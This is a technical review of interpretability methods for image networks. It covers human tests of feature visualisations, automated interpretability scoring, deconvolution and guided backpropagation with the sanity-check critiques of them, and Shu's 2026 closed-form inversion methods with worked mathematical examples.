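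With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. The newest designs did slightly worse, although most differences between models were not statistically significant. Accuracy was higher with photographs than with optimised images for all seven models tested with both. The researchers did not test optimised images for the two vision transformers, a newer type of network, because there was no generally accepted way to make such images for them.

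Optimised images helped participants noticeably more with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with an ordinary ResNet-50. This makes sense if the search usually goes wrong by producing tiny patterns that the network is oversensitive to. But photographs helped far more than optimised images even with the resistant network.

Participants were right more often when they felt sure for almost every model when they used photographs, but for two models at most when they used optimised images. Someone who feels that an optimised image has made a unit clear may therefore be no more likely to predict the unit's behaviour correctly.

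The most damaging result for both kinds of reference came from testing people on less extreme photographs. In the standard task, the two new photographs come from the extreme ends of the unit's range. For two versions of ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced them with slightly less extreme ones, such as a photograph at the 99th percentile of activation, which still excites the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with optimised images. With photographs as references, it fell further as the new images became less extreme, and the units that had been easiest to predict did not reliably stay easy.

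The references always came from the extremes, so the less extreme photographs may have excited the unit for a different reason. The researchers checked a sample of units and found that their activations formed one smooth distribution, with no separate peak at the top. This makes a different reason less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a unit could respond strongly to one subject and more weakly to another without any gap between the two sets of activations. Either way, recognising the images that excite a unit most takes much less understanding than knowing how it behaves.

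### Replacing the participants

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people.

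Let E⁺ be a unit's strongly activating references and E⁻ its weakly activating ones. The method first calculates s(q, E), the average similarity between a new image q and the images in a set E. Then

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

measures how much more q resembles the strongly activating references. If q⁺ is the new image that excites the unit strongly and q⁻ the one that does not, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

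p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

Here the function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 0.5 when neither image is a better match. The constant α sets how quickly the probability moves away from 0.5, and is the only number the researchers fitted to human answers. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new images.

The score predicts human performance well. Across units, its correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80, and noise in the human data limits any predictor to about 0.82. When scores and accuracy were averaged over each model, the correlation was 0.98. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to predict the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. A new group of 236 participants found the predicted easy units easier than randomly chosen ones, and the predicted hard units harder.

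They could then score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, using photographs as references. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower. During the training of a ResNet-50, its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as its accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that units first learn simple features, such as colours, and later replace them with more complex ones. If so, a high score may mean that a unit is simple, which is not always what someone studying a network wants.

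An exploratory test of sparse autoencoders on vision models found no systematic difference between the scores of the autoencoders' features and those of the original units. This is disappointing for a method intended to make features clearer, but it is weak evidence about human understanding because the test used an automated score and only extreme images.

Participants may be solving the task by comparing whole images for similarity, without forming a hypothesis about what a unit responds to. The score is calculated this way, and it predicts which units people find easy almost as well as the data allow. The 2023 experiment encouraged this approach by instructing participants to judge which set of references fitted an image better. The same units could still be easy for people and for DreamSim for different reasons.

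Automated scoring is also common for descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features in language models, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a redesign that made it about 150 times cheaper. But *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns that shortcuts in the evaluation data can inflate such scores, so it is valuable to check them against human answers, as was done for the 2024 score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also used human studies to evaluate its automated measures, one of which rates how clearly a feature's examples share a theme.

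### Replies in defence of optimised images

One objection is that the 2020 task was unfair because both the images to be judged and the references that won were photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mainly want to explain how networks behave on natural inputs. They add that supporters of optimisation often see its ability to go beyond natural images as an advantage, since this is supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to. If it does, the extra precision should also help with photographs.

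This is a good answer for predicting responses to ordinary images, but a less convincing one for finding out how a unit would respond when features that normally occur together appear separately, as with the spoon that looked like dog fur. The occlusion task partly addresses that question, but it only hides parts of photographs and doesn't combine features in unfamiliar ways. A test with unusual combinations would be fairer to optimised images and might show an advantage that these experiments could not detect.

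Another reply is that the optimised images in the Tübingen experiments came from essentially one method, published in 2017. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced another, MACO. It describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, fixes the strength of each at its average in natural photographs, and optimises only how the patterns line up. In an occlusion experiment with 174 people and three networks, MACO images helped participants predict the responses of output units better than images made with the 2017 method, which were not significantly better than showing no images.

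Görgün and colleagues used a similar task to test their own method, VITAL. For nine units inside ResNet-50, 42 participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. That 87% is far above the 67% from 2021, which suggests that these trials were easier. The experiment had no group that saw no references, so it cannot show how much any of the methods helped.

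In a study of VITAL, 58 people rated and described pictures. Their own descriptions of class pictures were closer to the correct class name for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion. They also gave VITAL higher ratings for how well its pictures of internal units matched the real images that most activate those units. This second result follows partly from VITAL's design, which uses strongly activating real images as its target.

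Neither the MACO nor the VITAL study reports a comparison with photographs as references, so it is unclear whether newer methods have closed the gap. The comparison is especially important for VITAL, because anyone using it on an internal unit must first collect the unit's top image patches and could simply look at those instead.

Defenders also argue that people should use optimised images together with other evidence. The MACO paper attributes the poor results of optimised images partly to a lack of realism and partly to researchers testing them in isolation. In the mixed condition of 2021, people did no better than with photographs alone, which doesn't support this argument. But that condition replaced four of the nine photographs with optimised images instead of adding to them, and the crowd workers typically spent only seconds on each trial. None of these experiments tested how a researcher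 may work, spending much longer on a unit and using one kind of picture to form a hypothesis and the other to check it.

Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated subjects, raise a further difficulty because one optimised picture may not show every subject. To address this, the researchers in the 2020 and 2023 experiments added a term to the search that rewards differences among the nine images, but participants still did better with photographs. In 2023, the researchers made this term as strong as they could for each unit while keeping the activations at least as high as those of any photograph. Newer methods may separate the subjects better. For a ResNet-50 channel that responds to both burritos and dogs' bodies, Görgün and colleagues show a MACO picture alongside separate VITAL pictures of each subject.

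Polysemantic units may also mean that single units are the wrong thing to visualise. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment assumes one feature per unit. Participants did better than chance, which suggests that this assumption is not entirely wrong, but a network could still encode many features as directions across several units. Optimised images of such directions might be more useful because they are less likely to mix unrelated subjects, but photographs might improve for the same reason.

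## Projecting activations backward: deconvolution and guided backpropagation

A unit's top-ranked photographs do not show which part of each photograph excited it. In 2013 and 2014, researchers tried to find that part by projecting the unit's activation backward through the network to form a picture. This takes one forward and one backward pass per image, with no search or training, and the pictures are often sharp and easy to recognise. But much of the recognisable detail comes from the input image rather than the activation. The same problem can affect any method that reuses information from the forward pass.

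### From one activation to a picture

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to find the pattern in an image that caused a particular activation. A deconvnet runs the trained network's operations in reverse. In the forward direction, each convolutional layer applies its filters and then a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. Some layers also use max-pooling, which in this network keeps only the largest value in each three-by-three region of a channel.

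The projection has six steps:

1. Run an image through the network and record where the largest value was in every pooling region. These records are the "switches".
2. In the layer of interest, keep one activation and set all the others to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros in the rest of the region.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be either.
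5. Filter: apply the layer's filters flipped vertically and horizontally, so that each value adds a copy of its filter's pattern to the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 down to the pixels, leaving out step 3 where a layer has no pooling.

Doubling the activation kept in step 2 doubles every value in the final picture, so the activation sets only the picture's brightness. The pattern depends on the network's weights and the switches.

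### What the projections revealed

For each channel, Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest activations from ImageNet's validation images and showed the original image patches alongside. The patches for one channel in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but the projections all showed the grass in the background.

The projections also suggested that features become more complex with depth. Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and coloured edges, those in layer 3 to textures such as mesh, and those in layer 4 to more specific things such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. Channels in layer 5 responded to whole objects in various poses. Projections made during training showed that features in the lower layers stabilised within a few passes through the data, while those in the upper layers took 40 to 50.

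Zeiler and Fergus then used the pictures to improve AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and the second-layer projections contained artefacts from sampling the image too coarsely. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7, and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four. The right class was then missing from the network's top five predictions for 16.5% of validation images, down from 18.1%. This improvement is weak evidence for the projections from higher layers, because first-layer filters can be viewed directly as small images and the second layer is only one step further from the pixels.

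They checked the projections from higher layers by sliding a grey square over three test images. When the square covered the region shown in a projection, the channel's activation dropped sharply. This is good evidence that the projection shows the right region, but a plain copy of that part of the photograph would also pass the test. That region is also not necessarily the one that matters most to the classification. In a picture of a car, the strongest layer-5 feature responded to text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

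### Three ways back through a ReLU

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* showed that a deconvnet is almost the same as ordinary backpropagation.

A deconvolutional network's switches and flipped filters do exactly what backpropagation does at the pooling and convolutional layers, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) identifies the ReLU as the only layer where the two methods differ.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced a third rule, guided backpropagation. Each rule decides whether to pass on the signal r that arrives from the layer above, and some also use z, the number that entered the ReLU in the forward pass:

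- Ordinary backpropagation passes r on if z was positive.
- The deconvnet passes r on if r itself is positive.
- Guided backpropagation passes r on only if both are positive.

Four units are enough to show every combination:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z, from the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| r, from the layer above | 4 | 5 | −6 | −7 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 4 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
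| Deconvnet | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit C was active and reduced the feature's activation, which only ordinary backpropagation records. Unit B was inactive and contributed nothing, but the deconvnet still passes the backward signal through it. Guided backpropagation keeps only active units that supported the feature, so its pictures are cleaner but leave out all the evidence against the feature.

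### How the source image gets into the picture

The smallest example of the problem is max-pooling over two numbers, h = max(x₁, x₂). Suppose we project h = 5 backward. The result is (5, 0) if the switch was recorded on the input (5, 1), but (0, 5) if it was recorded on (1, 4). The position comes from the input used to record the switch, because h = 5 does not indicate which number was larger.

Re-encoding similarity would not detect this, since the maximum is 5 in both cases. Both projections are preimages, and together they would correctly show that h does not record the position, but either one alone suggests that it does.

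The switches in a real network hold a lot of information. The first pooling layer in Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 channels of 55 by 55 outputs, so it has about 290,000 switches, each recording one of nine positions. A projection from a single activation uses only the switches in that activation's region of the image, but these can still hold far more information than the activation itself.

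Zeiler and Fergus themselves wrote that the switches are "peculiar to a given input image", which is why a projection resembles a piece of that image. Springenberg and colleagues added that the deconvnet does not directly visualise learned features. They applied deconvolution to a network trained without max-pooling, which therefore had no switches. It produced clear patterns for the first three layers, but no sharp, recognisable structure for higher ones. They attributed this to higher units responding to many variations of their subject, so that no single image best represents such a unit.

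Guided backpropagation worked on the same network without switches, but it still used the source image. Springenberg and colleagues point out that it replaces the switches with a record of which ReLUs the image activated. Because deconvolution and guided backpropagation both use the source image, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, distinguish them from their own method, which reconstructs an image from one layer's representation alone.

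### Recovering an image through random weights

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation through an untrained network returns approximately the input image. The proof covers a small convolutional network with random weights and many filters, and the result is the same whichever class output one starts from. This is evidence against the pictures showing what a network has learned, because an untrained network should then produce noise.

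The argument depends on averaging over many random filters. About half of them respond positively to any given image patch, and the ReLU blocks the rest. The filters that respond differ from one another, but their average resembles the patch, so summing enough of them produces a copy of it. Guided backpropagation does this for every patch because it keeps only positive signals from the layer above. In ordinary backpropagation, positive and negative signals are equally common and largely cancel, leaving noise.

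The deconvnet also gives noise in this small network, because it includes filters that did not respond to the patch. With max-pooling added, the image reappears, because the switches mostly select positive responses. Nie and colleagues confirmed both results in experiments, and found that a much deeper network, VGG-16 with random weights, returned the image in fine detail with either method.

Recovery is only partial in a trained network because its filters respond to some patterns and not others. Patches without edges and much of the background tend to disappear. The choice of class still makes little difference. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues compared the pictures for two randomly chosen classes and found much smaller differences with guided backpropagation and the deconvnet than with the ordinary gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that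 the trained VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient picture considerably but hardly changed the other two.

### Randomising a trained network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a general test. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception-v3 with random ones, starting at the output and working down in 17 stages, and compared the pictures before and after. The pictures from the ordinary gradient changed, but those from guided backpropagation did not, however much of the network they had randomised. They got similar results when they randomised one layer at a time.

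In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. The guided-backpropagation pictures changed somewhat but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned something sensible about it. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures much like those from guided backpropagation.

In their most striking example, an X-ray of a child's hand, a trained network and a completely random one gave nearly indistinguishable pictures.

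This result needs caution, because *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the code kept guided-backpropagation pictures identical when the early layers changed. The example also fits poorly with Nie and colleagues' finding that a random network returns background detail that a trained one loses. The main conclusion still holds, because randomising the last layer did not change the guided-backpropagation picture in Sixt and colleagues' test on VGG-16. The picture therefore cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

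### Backward rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in several other methods that modify backpropagation. Many of these methods divide a unit's score among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions and ignore negative ones, so each layer multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting signal into the same pattern, up to scale.

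For example, suppose each layer turns the signal (a, b) into ((2a + b)/3, (a + 2b)/3). After three layers, (1, 0) becomes about (0.52, 0.48) and (0, 1) becomes about (0.48, 0.52). The two signals were completely different at the top and are now nearly the same, so the picture hardly depends on which output is being explained.

This also happened in real networks such as VGG-16, where one such method gave almost identical pictures for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image. Of the modified rules Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT, which compares an input with a reference input and lets positive and negative signals mix, avoided the problem. The proof does not cover guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, whose extra ReLU makes them fail in a different way, but in the experiments they also ignored later layers. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed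 because most images in the standard datasets show one kind of object, so a picture that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks* argues that the outcome of such tests depends on the data and the task.

If an image contains only one object, a good picture and a bad one may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with more than one object and trained separate networks to identify different ones. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, as did the ordinary gradient. Its pictures highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network.

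This is a fair criticism of the original test, and it shows that training does affect the pictures. Nie and colleagues had also found this, since the trained convolutional layers determined which patches survived. But the new test compares networks trained for different tasks, so it does not show that guided backpropagation can distinguish between two classes in the same network.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) object that random weights are a special case. They extended the averaging argument to more backward rules and a wider range of random weights. The argument explains that randomising a layer changes the pictures so little because the random filters still add up to something like the input. Setting most of the weights in the top layers to zero instead removed much of the pictures' content, so some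 changes to the later layers do affect them.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the pictures show the information a network uses to decide, rather than how important each pixel is. The first claim seems too strong. If the picture is nearly the same for every class, it can show which parts of the image get through the network's filters, but not which of those parts a particular decision used.

Later work has mostly accepted the negative verdict. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) repeats the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model's parameters, which overstates the evidence from partly trained networks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses weight randomisation as a routine check on a new method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists guided backpropagation among the methods that fail such checks, and attributes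 these failures to using methods to answer questions they were not designed for.

### What the pictures are still good for

Backward projections can still help identify which details of a single image could have contributed to an activation. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant of guided backpropagation in this way, and explains that a pixel stands out only if a path of active units connects it to the output, with a positive effect at every step. This is useful for narrowing down which part of a retrieved photograph matters, as with the patch of grass, provided that the viewer checks the result by covering or editing that part.

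Losing information from the later layers also matters less when the prediction depends on local detail. Sixt and colleagues give the example of predicting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where low-level features are enough and the scans contain little conflicting evidence.

Zheng and colleagues fed the guided-backpropagation picture of each image back into a ResNet-18. When the output differed greatly from the output for the original image, the network was more likely to have been wrong about that image. The picture could therefore help identify doubtful predictions, even though it does not explain them.

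These methods are much less suitable for inversion because a sharp edge in the picture may come from the activation, the switches or the record of active ReLUs, and it is impossible to tell which from the picture alone. Shu (2026) instead tries to correct the ordinary backward signal, but those methods also need information from the source input's forward pass.

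## Closed-form inversion along the network's own derivatives

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard part of the backward signal. In 2026, Kaixiang Shu, an independent researcher, introduced two methods that keep the ordinary signal and correct it as it travels back to the pixels. Neither runs a search for each query, and both produce pictures that look far more like the source image than those from raw backpropagation. However, an experiment in the second paper shows that nearly all of this resemblance can come from the source image's derivatives rather than from the representation under study.

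### Local Adjoint Correctors

Shu calls the first method Local Adjoint Correctors. To get a picture of one channel, it keeps the channel's activations for the source image, sets those of every other channel in the layer to zero, and backpropagates. Without correction, the result is the gradient of half the sum of the channel's squared activations, so it shows which pixel changes would strengthen the channel's response overall.

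This raw picture is poor, partly because of how networks reduce resolution. Where a layer skips every other position in the forward pass, the backward pass fills the gaps with zeros, which can leave a chequered pattern. Small disturbances can also easily distort a weakened signal.

The method therefore places a corrector at each boundary between the network's stages, and one more on the finished colour picture. For each channel's grid v, the corrector computes

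v′ = γ · (v − mean of v) / (standard deviation of v) + β

where γ and β are two trained numbers. Because they are the same at every position, a corrector can change a grid's contrast and brightness but cannot add shapes to it. All the spatial detail has to come from the network's derivatives at the source image.

Training adjusts only γ and β, to reduce the pixel difference between the source image and a sum of the channel pictures from the deepest stage, each weighted by its channel's share of the total activation. The correctors then work for every layer of that network. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, they raised the SSIM with the source from 0.048 for raw backpropagation to 0.417. They helped much less with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, where the pictures had a correlation of 0.217 with the source, compared with 0.009 for untrained correctors.

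### The same scene in every channel

Surprisingly, each picture of a single channel from the deepest stage showed the whole scene, including the background. The pictures differed mainly in texture, colour and the brightness of particular regions. Shu calls this "shared-scene superposition".

To measure it, Shu looked for the single pattern that accounts for the largest share of the energy (the squared pixel values) in all the channel pictures of an image. That share averaged 77% for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, on photographs of birds, and 96% for ResNet-50 on photographs of pets. In scrambled versions of the pictures, the highest shares were 15% and 20%. After Shu subtracted the average channel picture from each one, the shares fell to 13% and 24%, close to those of scrambled controls. The channels therefore have one picture in common and little else that this measure can detect.

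Shu then combined the channel pictures using the classifier's own weights for the correct class. In the bird experiment, the channels with positive weights and those with negative weights each had 42.5% of their energy on the bird. An evenly spread picture would have about the same share, since the objects filled roughly 40% to 55% of the image. But when Shu added the two groups, the share rose to 72%. The proposed explanation is destructive interference, in which the background appears in both groups with opposite signs and largely cancels. The same test on ViT-B/16 showed no such gain.

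The pictures do not establish that every channel encodes the whole scene, because all the channels pass back through the same derivatives and correctors. Training also uses only eight sampled channels at a time, which probably pushes each of them towards showing the entire photograph.

The controls address part of this problem. Untrained correctors spread the energy across the image almost as evenly as trained ones (0.87 against 0.89, where 1 is perfectly even), but their SSIM for the bird photographs was only 0.014, compared with 0.378 for trained correctors. Training the correctors therefore accounts for the recognisable scene but not for the wide spread. Adding a mild penalty for spread-out pictures lowered the evenness to 0.74 and improved the reconstructions of birds, so how much of the scene a channel appears to contain depends partly on choices made in training. The controls randomise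 the correctors but leave the network intact, so they are not the test that Adebayo and colleagues applied to guided backpropagation.

An experiment that removed channels gives better evidence that the pictures are informative. Shu marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat and ranked the channels by how much of their pictures' energy fell on it. Removing 70% of the channels, starting with the highest-ranked, reduced the average probability of "Birman" on test photographs to 0.61, compared with 0.83 for removal in random order and 0.88 for removal starting with the lowest-ranked. The ranking used only one region of one photograph, but it predicted which channels mattered for other images.

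### Why a VJP is not an inverse

The correctors rescale each channel separately. In the second method, source-grounded inversion, Shu replaces them with matrices that can mix channels, and calculates these matrices with a formula instead of training them step by step.

Close to a given input, a layer behaves like a matrix J, the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every output number with respect to every input number. A small change d in the input changes the output by Jd. Backpropagation multiplies by the transpose, Jᵀ. Going from an output change back to an input change requires the inverse of J or, because J usually has none, the pseudoinverse J⁺. Of the input changes that come closest to producing the desired output change, J⁺ gives the smallest. Jᵀ and J⁺ are the same only when J neither stretches nor shrinks any of the directions it passes on, which is rare.

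In the two-number example, h is the sum of the two numbers, so J is the row (1, 1), and Jᵀ turns h = 4 into (4, 4), as before. The pseudoinverse gives (2, 2), the same preimage that the gradient search found from (0, 0) without using the variances.

Including the variances gives the best linear estimate,

x̂ = ΣJᵀ (JΣJᵀ)⁻¹ h

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, with 1 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Here ΣJᵀ is (1, 3) and JΣJᵀ is 4, the variance of h. For h = 4, the estimate is (1, 3).

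Jᵀ appears in this formula, so the backward signal is useful, but it lacks the corrections on either side of Jᵀ. These depend on how much the activations vary and how they vary together. In a deep network, J also changes with every image, and estimating the corrections for each image would be impractical. Shu instead fits one matrix per boundary that makes the corrections as well as possible on average.

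### Fitting the matrix

The fitting uses a set of calibration images. For each image and each chosen boundary in the network, the method records two things. H is the array of activations at that boundary. R is the signal that arrives there when one takes the activations at the next boundary up, divides them by the number of channels, and backpropagates them. The aim is a matrix G for which GR is as close as possible to H, so the method minimises

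E‖GR − H‖² + λ‖G‖²

where E is the average over the calibration images and the small positive number λ discourages very large entries in G.

Suppose one changes G slightly, by a matrix D. To a first approximation, the objective changes by twice the sum of D's entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of

E[(GR − H)Rᵀ] + λG

At the minimum, no small change can lower the objective, so every entry of this matrix must be zero. Writing S_RR for E[RRᵀ] and S_HR for E[HRᵀ] turns the condition into G·S_RR − S_HR + λG = 0, and therefore

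G = S_HR (S_RR + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. This is a matrix version of the Wiener filter, a standard tool for recovering signals from indirect measurements.

The formula recovers (1, 3) without being told the variances. In the example, the input has two channels and no positions, and R = (h, h). The average of h² is 4, the average of x₁h is 1 and the average of x₂h is 3. Both rows of S_RR are therefore (4, 4), while the rows of S_HR are (1, 1) and (3, 3). S_RR has no inverse because its rows are identical, but adding λI gives it one. Working through the formula, the rows of G are (1, 1) and (3, 3), all divided by 8 + λ. Applied to R = (4, 4), this gives

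(8, 24) / (8 + λ)

which approaches (1, 3) as λ shrinks. Shu sets λ to 1% of the average diagonal entry of S_RR. Here that is 0.04, and the estimate is (0.995, 2.985).

A layer of an image network has multiple channels at thousands of positions, so a matrix connecting every channel at every position to every other would be enormous. The method uses a Fourier transform to describe each channel's grid as a sum of wave patterns, then fits a separate matrix for each pattern to mix the channels. On ResNet-18, using one matrix for all the patterns reduced the pixel cosine with the source from 0.938 to 0.271, and preventing the matrices from mixing channels reduced it to 0.253.

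### Correcting the estimate and reaching the pixels

G is the same for every image, but J is not, so the first estimate can be wrong in ways that depend on the image. This is especially likely with attention and normalisation layers, whose derivatives change a great deal from one input to the next. A second correction uses the derivatives in the forward direction:

1. Multiply the first estimate, y = GR, by J to predict the activations at the next boundary up.
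2. Subtract the prediction from the activations there. The difference is the forward residual, e.
3. Multiply e by Jᵀ to bring it back down, which gives a new signal C.
4. Apply a second matrix to C to estimate the remaining error, and add the result to y.

The second matrix comes from the same least-squares formula, with C in place of R and the error H − y in place of H.

In the example, the first estimate sums to 3.98, so the residual is 0.02. The second correction brings the answer to within 0.0001 of (1, 3). If the source input was really (2, 2), the correction cannot recover it, because the remaining error lies along a direction that does not affect the sum and therefore does not affect the residual. In a real network, the residual can also be nonzero when the estimate is perfect, because derivatives ignore constant offsets. The second matrix therefore learns how residuals and errors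 are usually related instead of forcing the residual to zero.

To invert a whole network, the method starts from the representation or channel of interest and estimates the activations at the boundary below. It then uses this estimate as the activations for the next step and repeats both corrections, down to the pixels. ResNet-18 needs nine steps. The steps are essential, since a single matrix for the whole network gave a pixel cosine of only 0.072, but errors build up from one step to the next. When Shu supplied the true activations from above at each step, as a diagnostic, the result for ViT-B/32 rose from 0.70 to 0.94.

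### Results and costs

Shu compared the method with a 2,000-step preimage search on 16 images, using the last convolutional representation of ResNet-18. The closed-form inverses had an average pixel cosine of 0.939 with the source, compared with 0.035 for the search. Excluding calibration, each query took 0.139 seconds with the closed-form method and 24.4 seconds with the search.

The search did, however, find images that the network encodes much like the source, as intended. Their re-encoding cosine similarity was 0.958. In a separate test on 512 images, the closed-form inverses scored only 0.652 for ResNet-18 and 0.248 for ViT-B/32, so the new method is clearly worse by the standard of preimage search. Shu accepts that the two methods address different questions and does not call the search results incorrect.

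The results varied widely between networks. These are averages over 1,024 ImageNet photographs, with 4,096 other photographs for calibration:

| Network | Pixel cosine, first matrix only | Pixel cosine, both corrections | Storage for the matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.8 GiB |
| ResNet-50 | 0.889 | 0.931 | 25.4 GiB |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.734 | 0.845 | 15.5 GiB |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.312 | 0.702 | 3.0 GiB |
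| Swin-T | 0.178 | 0.504 | 6.0 GiB |

The second correction helped the two transformers, ViT-B/32 and Swin-T, by far the most, which would make sense if their derivatives vary more between images. Swin-T had a lower pixel cosine than ViT-B/32 but reproduced edges and fine structure better, with an SSIM of 0.519 compared with 0.314.

The transformers also need a lot of calibration data. With 512 images, ViT-B/32 reached a pixel cosine of 0.129. This rose to 0.648 with 2,048 images and 0.702 with 4,096, but doubling again added just 0.02. The matrices work only for the network that produced them. When Shu used matrices from one trained ResNet-18 on another, the pixel cosine was close to zero, so anyone who retrains a network has to repeat the calibration.

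One calibration can be reused for many inversions. With a single set of matrices for ResNet-50, Shu inverted four layers, four individual channels and a group of eight channels. For ViT-B/32, which divides an image into 49 patches, one set was enough to invert each patch's representation separately. About 42% of such a picture lay on the corresponding patch in an early layer, 14% in a middle layer and 6.5% in the last, so the pictures are not simply crops of the source.

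### Swapping the derivatives

The source image both produces the representation to invert and determines the derivatives used at every step of the inversion. In the paper's most important experiment, Shu separated these roles by inverting the representation of image A with derivatives determined by a different image, B.

With ResNet-18, the result was a picture of B, with a pixel cosine of 0.939 with B and 0.034 with A. Using A's representation instead of B's did not lower the pixel cosine with B, which was as high as when the representation and the derivatives came from the same image. Swapping the roles of the two images gave the equivalent result.

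For 128 image pairs, Shu also kept the representation of A fixed while gradually blending the image that supplied the derivatives from A into B. The output's cosine with A fell from 0.940 to 0.002, while its cosine with B rose from about zero to 0.940. Its cosine with the current blend stayed at or above 0.925 throughout. The method therefore reproduced whichever image supplied the derivatives.

Among the transformers, Swin-T's swapped pictures also resembled the image that supplied the derivatives, with a cosine of about 0.55. ViT-B/32's were not close to either image, though they were slightly closer to the one that supplied the representation (about 0.25) than to the one that supplied the derivatives (about 0.10). Shu summarises the results by saying that the derivatives select a "branch" and the representation modulates it, which fits ResNet-18 much better than ViT-B/32. Shu also cites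 a shuffling test in which ViT-B/32 followed the new source at 0.692, but this is hard to reconcile with the swap result.

### Whether the source belongs in the answer

Shu does not regard using the source image's derivatives as leakage. A representation alone cannot determine which of its preimages to return. The derivatives supply the missing information because they describe the computation that produced the representation. On this view, inversion applies to the representation together with that computation, and resemblance to the source describes the result but does not measure its correctness.

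Two controls support this reading. First, an all-zero representation gives an output of exactly zero, so the method does not add a fixed picture. Second, different channels of the same image give different pictures. The average pixel cosine between the pictures for three channels was 0.497 in ResNet-18, 0.230 in ViT-B/32 and 0.099 in Swin-T. If the method copied the source, all three values would be 1.

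The first control is weak because its result follows from the algebra. Every step multiplies its input by a matrix and adds no constant, so a zero input must give a zero output. A method that merely copied the source image, scaled by the overall strength of the representation, would also pass. The second control rules out pure copying and shows that the choice of channel affects the picture, but it does not measure how much of any one picture comes from the channel.

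A small example shows how much the derivatives can contribute. Let the feature be h = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, which depends on the input's distance from zero but not on its direction. Its derivatives at an input are (x₁, x₂), the input itself. The inputs A = (3, 1) and B = (−1, 3) both give h = 5. Sending 5 back through the derivatives at A gives (15, 5), which has a cosine of 1 with A. Sending 5 back through the derivatives at B gives (−5, 15), which has a cosine of 1 with B and 0 with A. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and have the same symmetric distribution, a fitted matrix only rescales these results. Each inversion therefore has a cosine of 1 with its own input, even though h contains no information about which of the two inputs produced it.

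ResNet-18 is less extreme, but the swap shows that its high pixel cosine is weak evidence for the same reason. The single-channel results support this. Pictures from three of the four individual ResNet-50 channels had a pixel cosine above 0.82 with the source, and two of them reached 0.92. Each channel is a grid of 49 numbers, which could record a rough layout at best, while the photograph has about 150,000, so most of the detail must have come from something other than the channel's values. Earlier backward projections had the same problem with max-pooling switches and ReLU patterns, and correcting the signal does not remove it.

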